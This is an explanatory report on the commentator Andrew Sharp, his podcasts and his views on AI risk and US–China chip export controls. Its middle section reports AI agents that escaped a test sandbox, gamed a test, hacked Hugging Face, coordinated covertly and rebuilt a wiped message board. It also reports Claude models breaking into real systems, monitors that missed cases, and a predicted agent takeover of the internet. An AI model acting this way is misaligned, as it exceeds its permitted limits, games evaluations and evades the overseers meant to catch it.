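# Andrew Sharp on the AI industry and US–China chip competition

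## Andrew Sharp's work and the record of his views

Andrew Sharp is a writer and podcaster in Washington, D.C., who covers basketball, technology and relations between the United States and China. He hosts two weekly podcasts, Sharp Tech with the technology analyst Ben Thompson and Sharp China with the China analyst Bill Bishop. He also writes essays on his own site, Sharp Text. Thompson sells all three as part of the Stratechery Plus subscription.

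The podcast Sharp Tech follows the companies that build and sell artificial intelligence, while Sharp China follows Beijing and Washington, which have been fighting over the chips it runs on. Sharp is the only regular participant in both podcasts. He started his career in another field, and Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls himself a "relative tech outsider."

### From basketball to Stratechery

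Sharp started in sports. *About Andrew Sharp* lists SB Nation and Vox Media first, then Grantland, ESPN's site for long writing on sports and culture, and then four years at Sports Illustrated as a senior NBA writer. ESPN closed Grantland in the autumn of 2015. Thompson, who did not yet work with Sharp, defended the decision in *Why ESPN Was Justified in Killing Grantland*. Three months after the closure, Sharp had a job at Sports Illustrated, as the sports-media site Awful Announcing reported in *Andrew Sharp is the latest former Grantland staffer to join SI*. He told the site that he would do reporting and features, with some columns.

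At Sports Illustrated, Sharp hosted a basketball podcast, Open Floor, with his colleague Ben Golliver. Thompson was a devoted listener. In *Stratechery Plus Adds Greatest Of All Talk*, he recalls that he and Sharp had become friends by the time the magazine's new owner, Maven, laid off half the staff, including Sharp. Thompson then pushed the two hosts to start their own show that listeners paid for, and they launched The Greatest of All Talk.

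Sharp attended Georgetown's law school while still at the magazine, then practiced law in Washington for two years. When he wanted to return to media in 2022, Thompson brought him to Stratechery. Thompson seems to have hired him as a host rather than an expert, since he praises Open Floor for its conversational tone, its running jokes and the way it rewarded loyal listeners.

The other two are the experts. Thompson started Stratechery, a newsletter on the strategy and business of technology companies, in 2013 and has written it full-time since 2014. He has also worked at Microsoft and Automattic and interned at Apple. Thompson writes in *About* that he lived in Taiwan for many years and moved back to the United States in 2025.

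Bishop co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch.com in the 1990s. In 2012 he founded Sinocism, a newsletter that sifts Chinese and English reporting on China. In *Get smarter about China*, he puts its readership at nearly 400,000. According to the Lowy Institute's *Bill Bishop*, he was in Beijing in the spring of 1989, from 1991 to 1993, and from 2005 to 2015.

### How the shows work

Thompson (2022), in *Sharp Tech and Stratechery Plus*, announced the Sharp Tech podcast in September of that year, when six episodes were already available. The oldest, from August 4, covered Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the history behind the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidizes domestic chip factories. Another discussed what AI was and what it might become, more than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The plan was to release one free episode and one subscriber-only episode each week, drawing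 on listeners' questions and feedback.

*Sharp China* followed that autumn as a joint venture with Bill Bishop's newsletter, Sinocism. Thompson said he found the newsletter essential but had always wanted more of Bishop's own opinions on the news, and a weekly conversation would give Bishop room for them. By the spring of 2026, directory entries listed 266 episodes of *Sharp Tech with Ben Thompson* and 134 of *Sharp China with Bill Bishop*.

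As host of both shows, Sharp introduces the week's news, asks the questions and reads out listeners' emails, while his co-host supplies most of the specialist analysis. Thompson's launch notice for Sharp China invited people to send in questions "for Bill," a good indication that Sharp's co-host does the answering.

This makes it easy to credit Sharp with views he does not hold. If he reads out a listener's objection to Bishop, or restates Thompson's argument to move the conversation along, he is relaying someone else's view. The roles are sometimes reversed. A mailbag episode that Sharp and Thompson released in October 2022 included "Interrogating Andrew on Tech" among its topics, and listeners write in to complain about Sharp's opinions as well as to ask for his co-hosts'.

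On Sharp Tech, Sharp and Thompson discussed Apple's Vision Pro headset, for which Apple had begun to offer Los Angeles Lakers games in immersive video. Thompson criticized Apple's approach and argued for a single camera and far more content. Sharp took up the criticism but remarked that the hardware was impressive. This account comes from StationLM's *Sharp Tech with Ben Thompson*, a machine-written digest of the episode, so the wording is not Sharp's and his pushback may have been milder or stronger than it appears. Still, the exchange fits his role as a host who grants the analyst's point and then adds what the analyst has left out.

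Sharp Text came later than the podcasts. When Thompson announced that Asianometry, Jon Yu's video series on semiconductors and other technology, was joining the bundle, he listed Sharp's technology and China podcasts among its contents but no essay site. Sharp describes Sharp Text as an extension of the podcasts, with one article a week, usually on something he has already discussed on air. A good deal of it is about basketball. In November 2026 the site published "X Marks the Rot," "Jensen Huang Was Always Going to Lose" (Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the chip designer) and "Wizards Groundhog Day" (the Wizards are Washington's NBA team). Some essays mix subjects, such as "Hormuz, Rushmore and a Sam Altman Story That Missed the Story" (Altman is the head of OpenAI), which Thompson's site listed in April 2026.

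Subscribers pay for most of this. In 2023 Thompson said that every podcast in the bundle had more than 10,000 paid listeners, with thousands more on the free feeds. Bishop's subscribers, who pay $20 a month or $218 a year, also get Sharp China. Sharp and Thompson both say they own no individual technology stocks. The payments company Stripe sponsors Thompson, who promises to disclose the tie whenever it may be relevant.

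Sharp's own disclosure bears more directly on China. Members of his family have invested in a critical minerals business, and he has advised them on geopolitics and strategy. Washington and Beijing bargain over minerals, so these ties are relevant to his opinions on trade with China. His disagreements with Thompson also need context, because Thompson brought him into the company where he now works. Sharp promotes that company through his byline page, *Andrew Sharp*, which consists of weekly round-ups of the best of Stratechery.

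### What each kind of source can show

Sharp's signed, dated essays are the best evidence of what he thinks, because he chose the words. They can also include remarks he first made behind the paywall. In *Some of All Fears*, from September 2026, Sharp writes that a Sharp Tech listener "castigated" him for failing to speak up for ordinary people who are terrified of AI. He then repeats what he had said on a members' episode, that he was "frustrated and exhausted" by leaders in the field who project their own anxiety onto everyone else. He was retelling this some weeks later and may have tidied up his remarks, but he plainly still held the view when he wrote the essay.

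Many episodes in the AI and chip story have no essay because Sharp writes only one article a week and divides them among basketball, technology and China. The weekly round-ups do not fill the gap, since a line recommending a Stratechery article is very weak evidence that Sharp agreed with it.

Recordings and full transcripts come next. They are the only way to establish who said what, and in reply to what. In November 2023 all three men discussed the chip ban, Taiwan and TikTok together. Bishop's post, *A Sharp Tech and Sharp China Crossover on the Chip Ban*, includes just over 64 minutes of audio and a link to a full transcript. A host may suggest an idea to get a reaction, or concede a point to keep things friendly, so a single spoken line should count for less than a position he returns to over months. Automatic transcripts can also attribute a sentence to the wrong speaker, so important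 quotations need to be checked against the audio.

Episode descriptions are weak evidence of Sharp's views because they establish little more than that a subject came up on a given date. In early 2025, Sharp Tech advertised a discussion of "various concerns with lifting the chip ban and implementing stricter controls on chipmaking equipment." The description doesn't show whose concerns these were. The episode's reading list included an article by Thompson, so he may have made the case for a new policy while Sharp raised the concerns, but nothing in the description confirms this.

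The same is true of the joint episode of February 19, 2025, for which Sharp China advertised an "extended debate on the chip ban." The description names Thompson and Bishop as the speakers. Sharp may have contributed a lot to that debate or only moderated it.

The least reliable sources are software-generated summaries of the audio, like the one of the Vision Pro exchange. They reduce an hour of talk to labels such as "primary critic," and can misreport a joke or a hypothetical as a sincere position. They are useful for finding the right episode, but a claim that rests on one alone should be treated as unconfirmed.

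The paywall limits how much of the better evidence the public can check. Thompson states in *Daily Update* that full access to Stratechery Plus costs $15 a month or $150 a year. The free feeds carry clips and the occasional full episode. Two Sharp China previews from February 2025 ran 12 and 16 minutes, while the three-way conversation in 2023 ran 64. Previews that short are likely to include the opening question but miss the argument that followed. Thompson also set up the listener-question episodes of Sharp Tech for subscribers only, and those are the ones in which people challenge Sharp directly and he has to answer. The public record therefore probably understates how often he states an opinion, and it surely understates how often he qualifies one.

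### Chips, controls and labs

Most of Sharp's recurring ideas about AI and China start with the hardware. An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by running it on vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting those numbers to improve its predictions. Training and using the model both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, much of which a machine can do in parallel. AI chips are processors suited to this work. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, a type of chip the company first sold for video games. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them at once.

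Nvidia designs its chips and writes the software that programmers use with them, then pays TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, to manufacture the chips. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, for Nvidia and many of its rivals. This lets each firm specialize, but it also makes much of the AI industry dependent on factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, warns that relying on any single manufacturer invites shortages and price spikes, and calls for more factories in more countries.

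US export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. In October 2022 the Biden administration used them to restrict China's access to advanced American-designed semiconductors, with the aim of "kneecapping China's development of AI," in the words of Phenomenal World (2025). These restrictions are the "chip ban" in the podcasts' titles. Sharp began his run as a host at almost the same time. Sharp Tech devoted an episode to the ban on October 18, and the first episode that Sharp and Bishop released, on October 27, dealt with its implications.

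The controls work at two points because one company designs a chip and another manufactures it. Washington can stop a Chinese company from buying the finished chip, which costs Nvidia a sale and immediately leaves the buyer short of computing power. Or it can stop a Chinese factory from buying chipmaking machines, which slows China's efforts to produce its own chips over many years. A government can tighten one control and relax the other, as the policy discussed on Sharp Tech in early 2025 would have done by allowing chip sales and restricting equipment. The longest-running dispute on the two shows is whether the United States should sell chips to China at all.

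The biggest American buyers of computing power include frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. They generally don't release their best models' weights. Customers send requests to servers run by the lab or its cloud partners and get answers back, so the lab can charge for each use, watch for abuse and cut people off.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, alter them, or build a business on them without asking. The developer cannot recall the copies. Export controls on chips do not prevent an American company from running a Chinese open-weight model on American machines, so Chinese developers can enter the US market without a data center there. In *AI*, his index of posts on the subject, Thompson summed up his own view of that competition in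 July 2026: "the frontier labs will be fine; we need to enable open U.S. alternatives."

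## AI companies: their competition and their warnings

Sharp had covered AI companies as businesses for four years before he addressed their warnings of catastrophe in September 2026. Most of that coverage is public only as episode descriptions, but these show which topics he and Thompson repeatedly discussed.

### The labs as competitors

ChatGPT, which first ran on GPT-3.5, arrived in November 2022, when the podcast was a few months old. In the spring of 2024 Sharp and Thompson were still working out what it meant. In one episode they used earlier technologies to predict AI's effect on the economy, and in another they discussed what Meta wanted from generative AI. By October 2025 they were using ChatGPT's launch as a point of comparison. When OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos, Sharp Tech advertised a discussion of Sora 2's parallels with "the GPT 3.5 release in 2022."

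In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within five days. Fortune (2023) relayed a Reuters report that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board warning of a new AI that could threaten humanity. Some staff thought the project, called Q*, might be a breakthrough, though it could reportedly only pass basic mathematical tests. Sharp returned to the story almost three years later in *Some of All Fears*, where he links to the Reuters report and mentions how disturbed Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly was.

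One exchange about Meta does show which host held which view. In September 2025, Thompson complained on air that the company couldn't ship AI products. Ninety minutes after they finished recording, the hosts reconvened to "make Ben eat his words" and react to Vibes, Meta's new feed of AI-generated videos. Thompson was still critical in August 2026, when he called Meta's promises about future AI products more disconcerting than its disappointing earnings.

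Google looked like the winner that autumn. The hosts discussed the strong benchmark results of its Gemini 3 model and Google's lasting cost advantage from designing its own AI chips, while most rivals depend on Nvidia. Two weeks later Altman declared a "Code Red," and the hosts turned to ChatGPT's market position and the advertising business OpenAI had failed to build. Before the end of December they were discussing OpenAI's strategic advantages over Google.

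Sharp and Thompson put "Anthropic's Super Bowl Lies" in the title of a February 2026 episode and "The Year of Anthropic Continues Apace" in the title of an April one. By September, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), Anthropic was worth $965 billion and heading for what could be the largest stock market debut in history. In July, Thompson had asked whether OpenAI was abandoning the chat category it pioneered.

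### Ten days in September

The dispute that Sharp joined began with an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking skills of several models when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of their isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a full account on August 26.

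On September 7 a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By Newton's count the post drew 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

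In his September 18 essay, Sharp grants that "AI anxiety is rational" but calls the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible." He complains that people in the field amplify every bit of evidence for their thesis, without qualification, to millions of people too busy with jobs and families to notice the pattern.

### Whether AI leaders deserve deference

Sharp first questions the people giving the warnings. "Some people are just crazy," he writes, and the public should treat the frontier AI community as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong." He compares today's AI leaders unfavorably with Bob Noyce, the co-founder of Intel, and Steve Jobs. He calls the current leaders "jittery and off-putting and profoundly secular" and says they know little of the world beyond San Francisco's AI scene.

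The remarks about temperament don't show whether the warnings are right, since a jittery person or a varsity athlete could be right or wrong about a danger. Sharp's better point is that people who have held a belief for years, among colleagues who share it and with money at stake, tend to read whatever happens next as confirmation.

Newton, citing the Washington Post, notes that Hubinger has issued such warnings for years, and in a 2022 talk guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us would do so. Marketing is an unlikely explanation, because Claude did not exist then and nobody was preparing a share sale. But Hubinger also held the conviction well before this summer's events, as we would expect if Sharp's account is right.

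Still, having a reason to discount an estimate doesn't justify ignoring it. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and nobody has a method for calculating the risk. But a skeptic who divided his figure by ten would be left with a 1% chance of extinction within a decade, which is still a reason for concern. Sharp's indifference makes sense only if the true figure is close to zero, and the character of the people in the field can't establish that.

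Other critics of the labs share his distrust but draw a different lesson from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He would take Amodei "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power." Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that critics can reasonably accuse the AI companies of marketing and of trying to capture their regulators, but thinks the warnings still deserve attention. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that the threats are real and that Anthropic is making things worse, according to the title of a podcast interview by Patel, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*. One can therefore refuse to defer to AI executives and still want strict rules for them, and arguably the refusal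 makes those rules more urgent.

Amodei (2026) had also criticized the tone that Sharp dislikes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he warned against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024. Sharp's essay would have been stronger if he had distinguished between people in the field who talk like this and people who don't.

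Sharp is not always strict about his own sources, either. He links to posts on X to support his claims that the Hugging Face behavior was nothing new and that bioweapons are very hard to make. Those posts may well be right, but if readers shouldn't defer to Anthropic's alignment lead, they have no obvious reason to defer to the posts.

### The record of past alarms

Sharp's second argument is that these people have raised false alarms before. He cites three items from Amodei's record, which are quite different from one another.

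The oldest is GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019. Sharp says that Amodei and other researchers then at OpenAI believed it was too dangerous to release. That February, OpenAI did withhold the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a much smaller version at the same time, described this approach as an experiment, and put out larger versions in stages. In November 2019 it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

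Sharp is right that GPT-2 proved harmless by any later standard, and OpenAI's caution looks excessive now. But OpenAI was worried that people would misuse a text generator, not that a machine would escape and kill anyone. It also changed course within nine months as evidence came in, which zealots rarely do. GPT-2 is a fair precedent for the claim that AI leaders overrate new models, but it has little bearing on loss of control.

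The deadline for Amodei's forecast about jobs has not passed. Sharp describes the forecast as saying that AI could "soon" eliminate half of entry-level jobs and bring 20% unemployment. In an interview with Axios in May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which gives the prediction until May 2030. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the same range and pointed to a sharp drop in entry-level hiring for programmers, which is at most an early hint. Amodei may turn out to be badly wrong, but Sharp counted the prediction against him more than three years before the deadline.

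The last item is Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI will have a catastrophic impact on civilization. This is the probability of an event that hasn't happened, so it doesn't belong on a list of failed predictions. Sharp's real objection seems to be that such statements are "vague and unfalsifiable," and he has a point, because no number of uneventful years would refute a 10% chance.

Amodei has not sounded every alarm about AI, however. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pausing AI "made little sense" when campaigners proposed it in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently in the world and studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A skeptic could answer that Anthropic was behind in 2023 and a pause would have hurt it, so his change of mind is weak evidence of good judgment.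 It does at least show that his position has changed with the technology.

### Hugging Face

In a single sentence, Sharp calls the incident "interesting" but says the behaviors were "not emergent," the reporting from safety organizations was arguably too dramatic, and the fallout was "exceptionally limited."

He is largely right about the fallout. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Amodei considers the episode a turning point but concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

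Researchers often use "emergent" for an ability or habit that appears in a model without anyone having trained for it. OpenAI traces much of the agents' behavior to training. The agents were cheating on a test by searching for its answers online. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Complex cheating had become more common during a training run that fed into the main model, and the training had reinforced it. The agents also found ways to pass messages to one another, and OpenAI believes they had generalized this from exercises in which agents are supposed to cooperate.

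The behavior had a cause in training, so Sharp's description is defensible, but it is less comforting than it sounds. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to do any of this, and for weeks the people responsible for security did not realize what was happening. Engineers can try to fix that cause, but any lab that trains models in a similar way may get similar results. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

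Sharp doubts that rogue agents will ever have "any volition or malicious designs of their own." OpenAI's account suggests that agents may go rogue without them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The agents had no good way to give up. Many already had the answer they needed but, because they had misjudged how the test was graded, kept attacking Hugging Face for days without gaining any points or other benefit.

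The charge of drama also has some support. Platformer recounts that two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety lab, spent six days investigating and produced a 91-page report. Amodei takes from METR the picture of a "fanatically devoted collective." OpenAI describes a less unified group, in which agents got in each other's way, some refused to take part because they judged the hacking unethical, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. Yet one agent that had hesitated over attacking a real company went ahead once another agent told it to.

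In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases, unrelated to Hugging Face, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run involved a single copy of the model, and Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. Sharp could cite all of this, including that Anthropic does not think it has found a new kind of misalignment.

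He would have to quote the rest too. In July Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures because Claude believed its targets were simulated. It now says the models were biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that they were reckless. It calls the incidents serious and more severe than anything it had previously reported about its models. Its testing before release had not revealed the risk of them.

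In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asks how often such incidents have happened without anyone knowing. Anthropic's work gives part of the answer. Its first search missed a January break-in, which the company found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. Such incidents seem rare, at least at Anthropic, but a lab can overlook one for more than half a year.

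Sharp's calm was not unusual at Stratechery. On July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted its role, Thompson wrote that the takeaways were "more encouraging than people realize." OpenAI did not publish its findings on the causes until five weeks later. Sharp wrote three weeks after that, so his dismissal needed more than one sentence of argument.

### Barriers and human intervention

Sharp is more persuasive when he discusses specific catastrophes. A rogue AI that wanted to kill billions with a bioweapon would find the practical work very difficult. Nuclear arsenals require several people to authenticate a launch, and even Russia's "dead hand" system, designed to retaliate after a first strike, reportedly needs a human to activate it. Most large companies and financial institutions keep offline backups, so an attacker could not simply erase the country's bank records.

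These are real obstacles, and people who forecast doom often skip over them, but they work best against a machine acting alone. Amodei's list of dangers includes the misuse of AI for bioterrorism, where a person would do the physical work. Launch procedures that depend on people can fail if those people are deceived, and Alexander asks whether the agents would have tricked Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. (One agent did suggest emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but another objected.) Offline backups would let a bank recover its records, but they wouldn't keep it running during the attack. They also don't address the harm Amodei predicts, that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

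Sharp's broadest argument is that the doomsayers assume people will be "completely powerless to intervene." The blogger Manton Reece (2026) picked out this passage the next day when recommending the essay as "long, well-researched."

The evidence from OpenAI's timeline is mixed. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July the security staff repaired the damaged system and, without understanding what it had been used for, wiped the agents' message board. The agents rebuilt it within days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on July 20. People did stop the attack, but about eight weeks after the first sign of trouble.

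The remedies look better than the response did. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and that the safeguards on its public products can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had not applied those safeguards to the test. At Anthropic, the worst-behaved model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of simulated reruns, against roughly 30% for two newer models. Sharp has this kind of progress in mind when he says that people can use technology to innovate solutions. But he should worry that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed Anthropic's worst case, because the monitor also accepted the reasoning that everything was simulated.

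"Completely powerless" is the wrong description of Amodei. In his September essay, he set out a plan for intervening. He wants every frontier lab to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states. Training would continue more slowly, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what people choose to do.

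The two men are therefore closer than the essay suggests. Sharp concedes that the leaps in technology behind the warnings "may well be foreseeable." He can imagine agents that escape, roam the internet and scam people for money to pay for their computing. Most important, he is sure that "some version of recursively self-improving AI will exist soon if it doesn't already." Recursive self-improvement means that each generation of AI does more of the work of building the next.

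That last concession ought to trouble Sharp more than it does, because it is Amodei's first reason for slowing down. Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, and he fears it will outpace researchers' ability to understand and control what they build. All of the barriers Sharp describes apply to the systems of 2026, or to systems not much better. If he expects AI to start improving itself, he needs a reason to think that monitoring, backups and human judgment will improve as fast. He may have one, since defenders can use AI too. But Stratechery's *Hugging Face* summarizes a piece by Thompson as arguing that the incentives in cybersecurity with AI agents favor offense.

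Amodei's warning about the internet will be the first of the warnings Sharp dismisses that can be checked. Amodei predicted that the swarm would become capable of taking over the internet in 6 to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. The result may still be hard to interpret, because he predicted only what the swarm could do. If no takeover happens, he may have been wrong, or the safeguards may have worked.

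## Nvidia's chip sales to China

Amodei's plan to slow AI down gets harder if Chinese labs can buy all the computing power they want, because American companies are unlikely to slow down while rivals catch up. Since 2022, Washington has repeatedly changed its policy on how much Nvidia may sell them. Of Sharp's co-hosts, Thompson broadly favors selling and Bishop doubts that sales can achieve what Nvidia promises, but Sharp's own view is harder to establish.

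### How Washington measures a chip

For years American officials applied what they called a sliding scale, under which China could buy advanced technology as long as the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible." The chip controls followed three weeks later.

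To limit chips by computing power, the Commerce Department ranks them with a score called total processing performance. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so without this multiplication a chip's score would depend on which number length the manufacturer chose to advertise. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

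The 2022 rules set the limit at 4,800, but they covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training spreads work across many chips, so slow links hold it back. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Thompson (2026) recounts in *Obituaries* that Nvidia responded immediately by releasing the A800 in China, an A100 with a third of its links disabled. The A800 could still calculate as fast as the A100. Thompson thinks Nvidia followed the same approach in everything that came after, doing the least it could to obey the letter of the law while ignoring its spirit.

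In October 2023 the Biden administration dropped the condition about links, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a lower tier starting at 2,400 and a test of a chip's processing power relative to its area. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The A100 and H200 figures below come from Nvidia's data sheets, and the H20 figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

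| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |

The H20's score is 296 × 8, or 2,368, which is 32 points below the lower tier. The H200's score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, which is 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the limit that had applied since 2022.

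The score exaggerates the difference for some uses. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, which often takes longer than the calculations. The H200's memory is only 20% faster than the H20's, so a Chinese company would gain much less than the scores suggest by using H200s to run a finished model for its customers. It would gain a great deal by using them to train a new model, because arithmetic matters more in training.

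### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 because of its fast memory, although its processing score had kept it outside the earlier limits. The administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion write-down on its inventory. A month later Huang called export controls "a failure," according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). Thompson interviewed him in Taiwan that same week for Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025).

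In July the administration changed course and told Nvidia it would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from those sales. But the business didn't come back. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over supposed security holes in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In October Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to* (2025).

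Huang cites that collapse as evidence against American policy. American rules caused much of it, but not all of it. Washington had agreed to reopen sales three months before he gave the figure, and by the time he did, Beijing was also keeping Nvidia out.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Thompson wrote on Stratechery that Trump had "effectively unwound the Biden era chip controls." Thompson agreed with the decision and called it a return to longstanding US policy. That description is fair with respect to the sliding scale, since the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips.

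Sharp and Bishop discussed the news two days later on Sinocism's *Sharp China*. The show notes list "dubious claims" in Trump's announcement, the revenue share, and how many American chips Beijing would let Chinese companies buy.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule. It would consider license applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score too high. The rule also limited Nvidia's shipments of each chip to China to half the number it sold in the United States. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, on their way to China.

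China responded by halting H200 purchases on January 7, according to The Information's *Nvidia Juggles Mixed Messages on Chip Longevity*. The same outlet had earlier run the headline *China Tells Tech Companies to Halt Nvidia H200 Chip Orders*. Reuters reported later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch. China seems to have been rationing the chips rather than refusing them, which leaves Chinese officials in control of how much business Nvidia gets.

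The January policy still appears to govern direct sales in December 2026. The main addition is a rule on renting chips, which critics of the Commerce Department had wanted for years. It came during the upheaval at Nvidia.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang's case for selling to China starts with software. Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform the company introduced in 2006, and they have built a huge collection of tools on it. A Chinese lab that can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing for CUDA, and the more it writes, the more work it would have to redo to switch. If Washington cuts the lab off, its engineers will write for Huawei's chips instead. They will help find and fix bugs in Huawei's software, and the lab's orders will pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. Eventually Huawei could sell both the chips and the software abroad. On this view, a sale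 to China earns money for Nvidia and takes a customer away from the company most likely to replace it.

Thompson partly agrees. He had interviewed Huang five times by March 2026, most recently in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), where they discussed China again. He reasoned similarly about memory chips in mid-2026, when he warned on Stratechery that the three big manufacturers might regret giving Chinese rivals an opening, because customers who can't get what they want from the leader give a weaker supplier the practice it needs.

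Bishop replies that China's leaders are set on self-reliance whatever chips Washington allows them to buy. They have watched the United States restrict chip sales, allow them, restrict them again and then charge a fee for them. They would be foolish to let the country's AI industry depend on a supply that an American president can easily cut off. They can import the chips they need while keeping enough of the market closed to guarantee Huawei customers.

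The events of 2025 and 2026 fit Bishop's account better than Huang's. Washington reopened sales twice, and both times Beijing told its companies to hold back. A government that wanted the best chips at the best price would have encouraged them to buy. Beijing may have been bargaining for better chips, or for relief from other controls, and might have relaxed if it had got them. But Chinese developers will come to depend on Nvidia only if they can choose freely between it and Huawei, and Beijing has shown that it will make that choice for them.

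Bishop's point is also awkward for some supporters of the chip ban. If Beijing would have pursued self-reliance anyway, the ban can't have been the main cause, as Huang alleges it was, but ending the ban won't weaken Huawei much either. That leaves a simpler trade in which Nvidia gets revenue, the US Treasury gets a quarter of it, and Chinese labs get computing power they could not otherwise have. Whether the trade is a good one depends on how much one fears what the labs will do with that computing power.

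Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants strict controls, disputes the commercial case for the sales. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he argues that there is no real competition for customers at the moment, because every AI developer is short of computing power and China can make only a limited number of much weaker chips. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Chinese buyers will use Nvidia's H200s alongside Huawei's chips rather than in place of them. He also thinks Huang is wrong to focus on whose chip a model runs on, because what the model can do matters far more.

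The shortage argument is stronger for the present than for later years. Huawei is trying to make more chips and may eventually have stock to sell and need customers, so a supporter of sales could accept everything Mowshowitz says about 2026 and still worry about 2030. Competition from Nvidia could also force down Huawei's prices even while chips are scarce.

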